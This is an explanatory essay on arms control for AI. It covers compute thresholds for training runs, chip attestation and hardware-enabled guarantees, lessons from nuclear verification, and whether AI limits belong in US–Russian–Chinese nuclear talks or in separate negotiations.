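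The same program can have permitted and forbidden uses. Software that finds vehicles in satellite images could count lorries at a port or search for missile launchers, and removing it to prevent the search for launchers would also prevent the lorry counts. Letting inspectors examine how the program works would also help a rival learn to fool it.

These difficulties explain why many proposals to limit AI concentrate on computer chips. Training the largest models takes many thousands of advanced chips, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. The chips and buildings are physical objects, so the parties to an agreement could count them.

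### Limits on training AI

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of computing. Neither country would have to stop developing AI, but each would warn the other of large runs, which could reduce the risk of a surprise.

The agreement would work in four steps:

1. The two countries would agree on a threshold and on which chips it covered.
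2. Companies and other operators of large computing centres would keep tamper-evident records of how they used those chips.
3. A joint body would compare the records with chip inventories and other evidence, such as electricity use.
4. If something didn't match, the body could ask for access to the site.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁷ operations and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A declared centre with 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 116 days. A secret centre with 5,000 chips would need more than six years, so a country could not cheat quickly by hiding a few thousand chips.

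But the threshold would go out of date. If better training methods halved the computing required each year, after three years the secret centre could train an equally capable model in less than ten months, using only an eighth of the threshold. A country could also split a training run between several companies. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities by doing more computing when people use them, without a new training run.

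The records could also reveal too much, such as how quickly a country could gather computing power in an emergency or which sites work for its military. Daley compares a computing centre to a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, because inspectors looking for a forbidden use of either would also see legitimate secrets. He fears a cycle in which a country restricts access to protect its secrets, the restrictions raise more doubt about compliance, and critics demand more access.

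Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Inspectors would use equipment that separated the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the inspectors had collected and kept. The idea resembles the information barriers that physicists have designed for warheads. Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown it would work for a large computing centre against a determined government.

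### Guarantees built into chips

Chips could produce some of the evidence through attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a short statement about the work it has done. Inspectors could check the signature and learn that a run stayed below the threshold without seeing the model or its training data.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a design that goes further by letting hardware enforce the rules. A secure processor would sit beside each AI chip, inside a casing that protected both from tampering. The processor would check whether a job followed the agreed rules and could block one that did not. The countries could update the rules without replacing the hardware.

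If one country could update the rules alone, it might be able to switch off its rival's computers in a crisis. If every update needed both countries' approval, either could keep an outdated threshold in place by refusing. Both would also have to trust that the chipmaker had not hidden a way around the rules. Older chips would not have the secure processor.

A more basic problem for nuclear talks is that training a program to recognize missile trucks takes far less computing than training the largest language models, so a country could do it well below any threshold meant for those models. The same is true of much of the software that sorts missile warnings. Limits on training would mostly address Pimpale's concern about cheaper satellites, drones and interceptors, and would do little about the tracking and decision-support tools that militaries are building now.

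### Lessons from nuclear verification

People who propose limits on AI often borrow from nuclear agreements, but *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns that they tend to confuse two kinds of checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian programmes to weapons. Arms control treaties let rivals check each other's compliance with limits on weapons they both have. An agency that inspected civilian computing centres would resemble the IAEA. A US–Chinese limit on military AI would be closer to New START, and would need rules that both militaries could accept.

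Panda and McKeon argue that politics, more than technology, has been the main obstacle to strong nuclear verification. Daley's history of the 1963 test ban talks supports them. The Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Scientists could estimate how easily a country might disguise a small underground explosion, but they couldn't say how much risk a government should accept. The treaty signed that year allowed underground tests to continue.

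They also recommend doing the technical work before leaders are ready to negotiate. Daley cites an international group of scientists that spent two decades developing methods later used to monitor the global test ban. He thinks AI is changing too fast for such a long process and suggests short rounds of testing, with results that experts can revise. The tests would measure how much cheating a method could detect, how much secret information it leaked, and how soon it gave warning.

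A method of proving that a computer had run only an approved program could benefit nuclear talks even if no limit on AI followed, because it might help countries trust equipment for counting warheads or trucks. It would be less useful for a clause on human control, where the main difficulty is knowing how people would behave in a crisis.

### One negotiation or several?

A single negotiation would let countries trade concessions on AI for concessions on weapons. The United States could accept a cap on tracking satellites, for instance, if Russia accepted limits on its shorter-range warheads. Each country might refuse to make its concession without the other's. A combined treaty could also stop countries from responding to a ceiling on missiles by spending more on software that finds the other side's missiles.

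SALT I and its companion treaty on missile defence were a deal of this kind, but both governments already wanted to limit missile defences. Russia has not asked for limits on tracking software, so Washington would gain little by offering them now. If Russian or Chinese officials asked for them, the case for combining the subjects would be much stronger.

Every added subject also gives someone another reason to reject an agreement. Reagan and Gorbachev got the INF Treaty by setting aside their dispute over missile defence. Missile defence remained a problem for later treaties, as supporters of a combined approach could point out, but the INF Treaty still eliminated the missiles it covered.

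Defence ministries control missiles and can carry out most of a nuclear treaty themselves, but a limit on AI training would also depend on AI companies, cloud providers, chipmakers and the other countries that host computing centres. New START kept the same three ceilings for 15 years, whereas a computing threshold might need to change every year. If one treaty covered both, a dispute over the threshold could end the limits on missiles.

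But separate talks might produce nothing. A UN conference on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 without settling whether countries would negotiate binding rules, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Daley points out that a country with a large lead in AI would have little reason to join even a warning agreement if it expected the lead to last. Negotiating AI and nuclear limits together might give that country something in return, but it could equally decide its lead was worth more than any nuclear limit.

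AI restrictions are probably best divided by subject between nuclear talks and separate talks. Human control and protection for command systems belong in nuclear talks, because the same officials are responsible for the weapons and the launch procedures. Limits on AI training belong in separate talks, where governments can bring in companies and revise the rules quickly. Nuclear talks could also cover limits on tracking if a country offered something in exchange. None of these restrictions should be a condition for starting nuclear talks, since a demand for AI rules could delay a simple exchange of missile data.

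Russia has said that nuclear-weapon states should discuss AI in nuclear command among themselves first, and the United States dislikes global AI rules. A small meeting would therefore suit both countries better than a UN negotiation. The dialogue on nuclear risks promised in Shenzhen could provide such a meeting. American, Russian and Chinese officers could compare what they mean by human control, starting with whether a president may approve retaliation before an attack.
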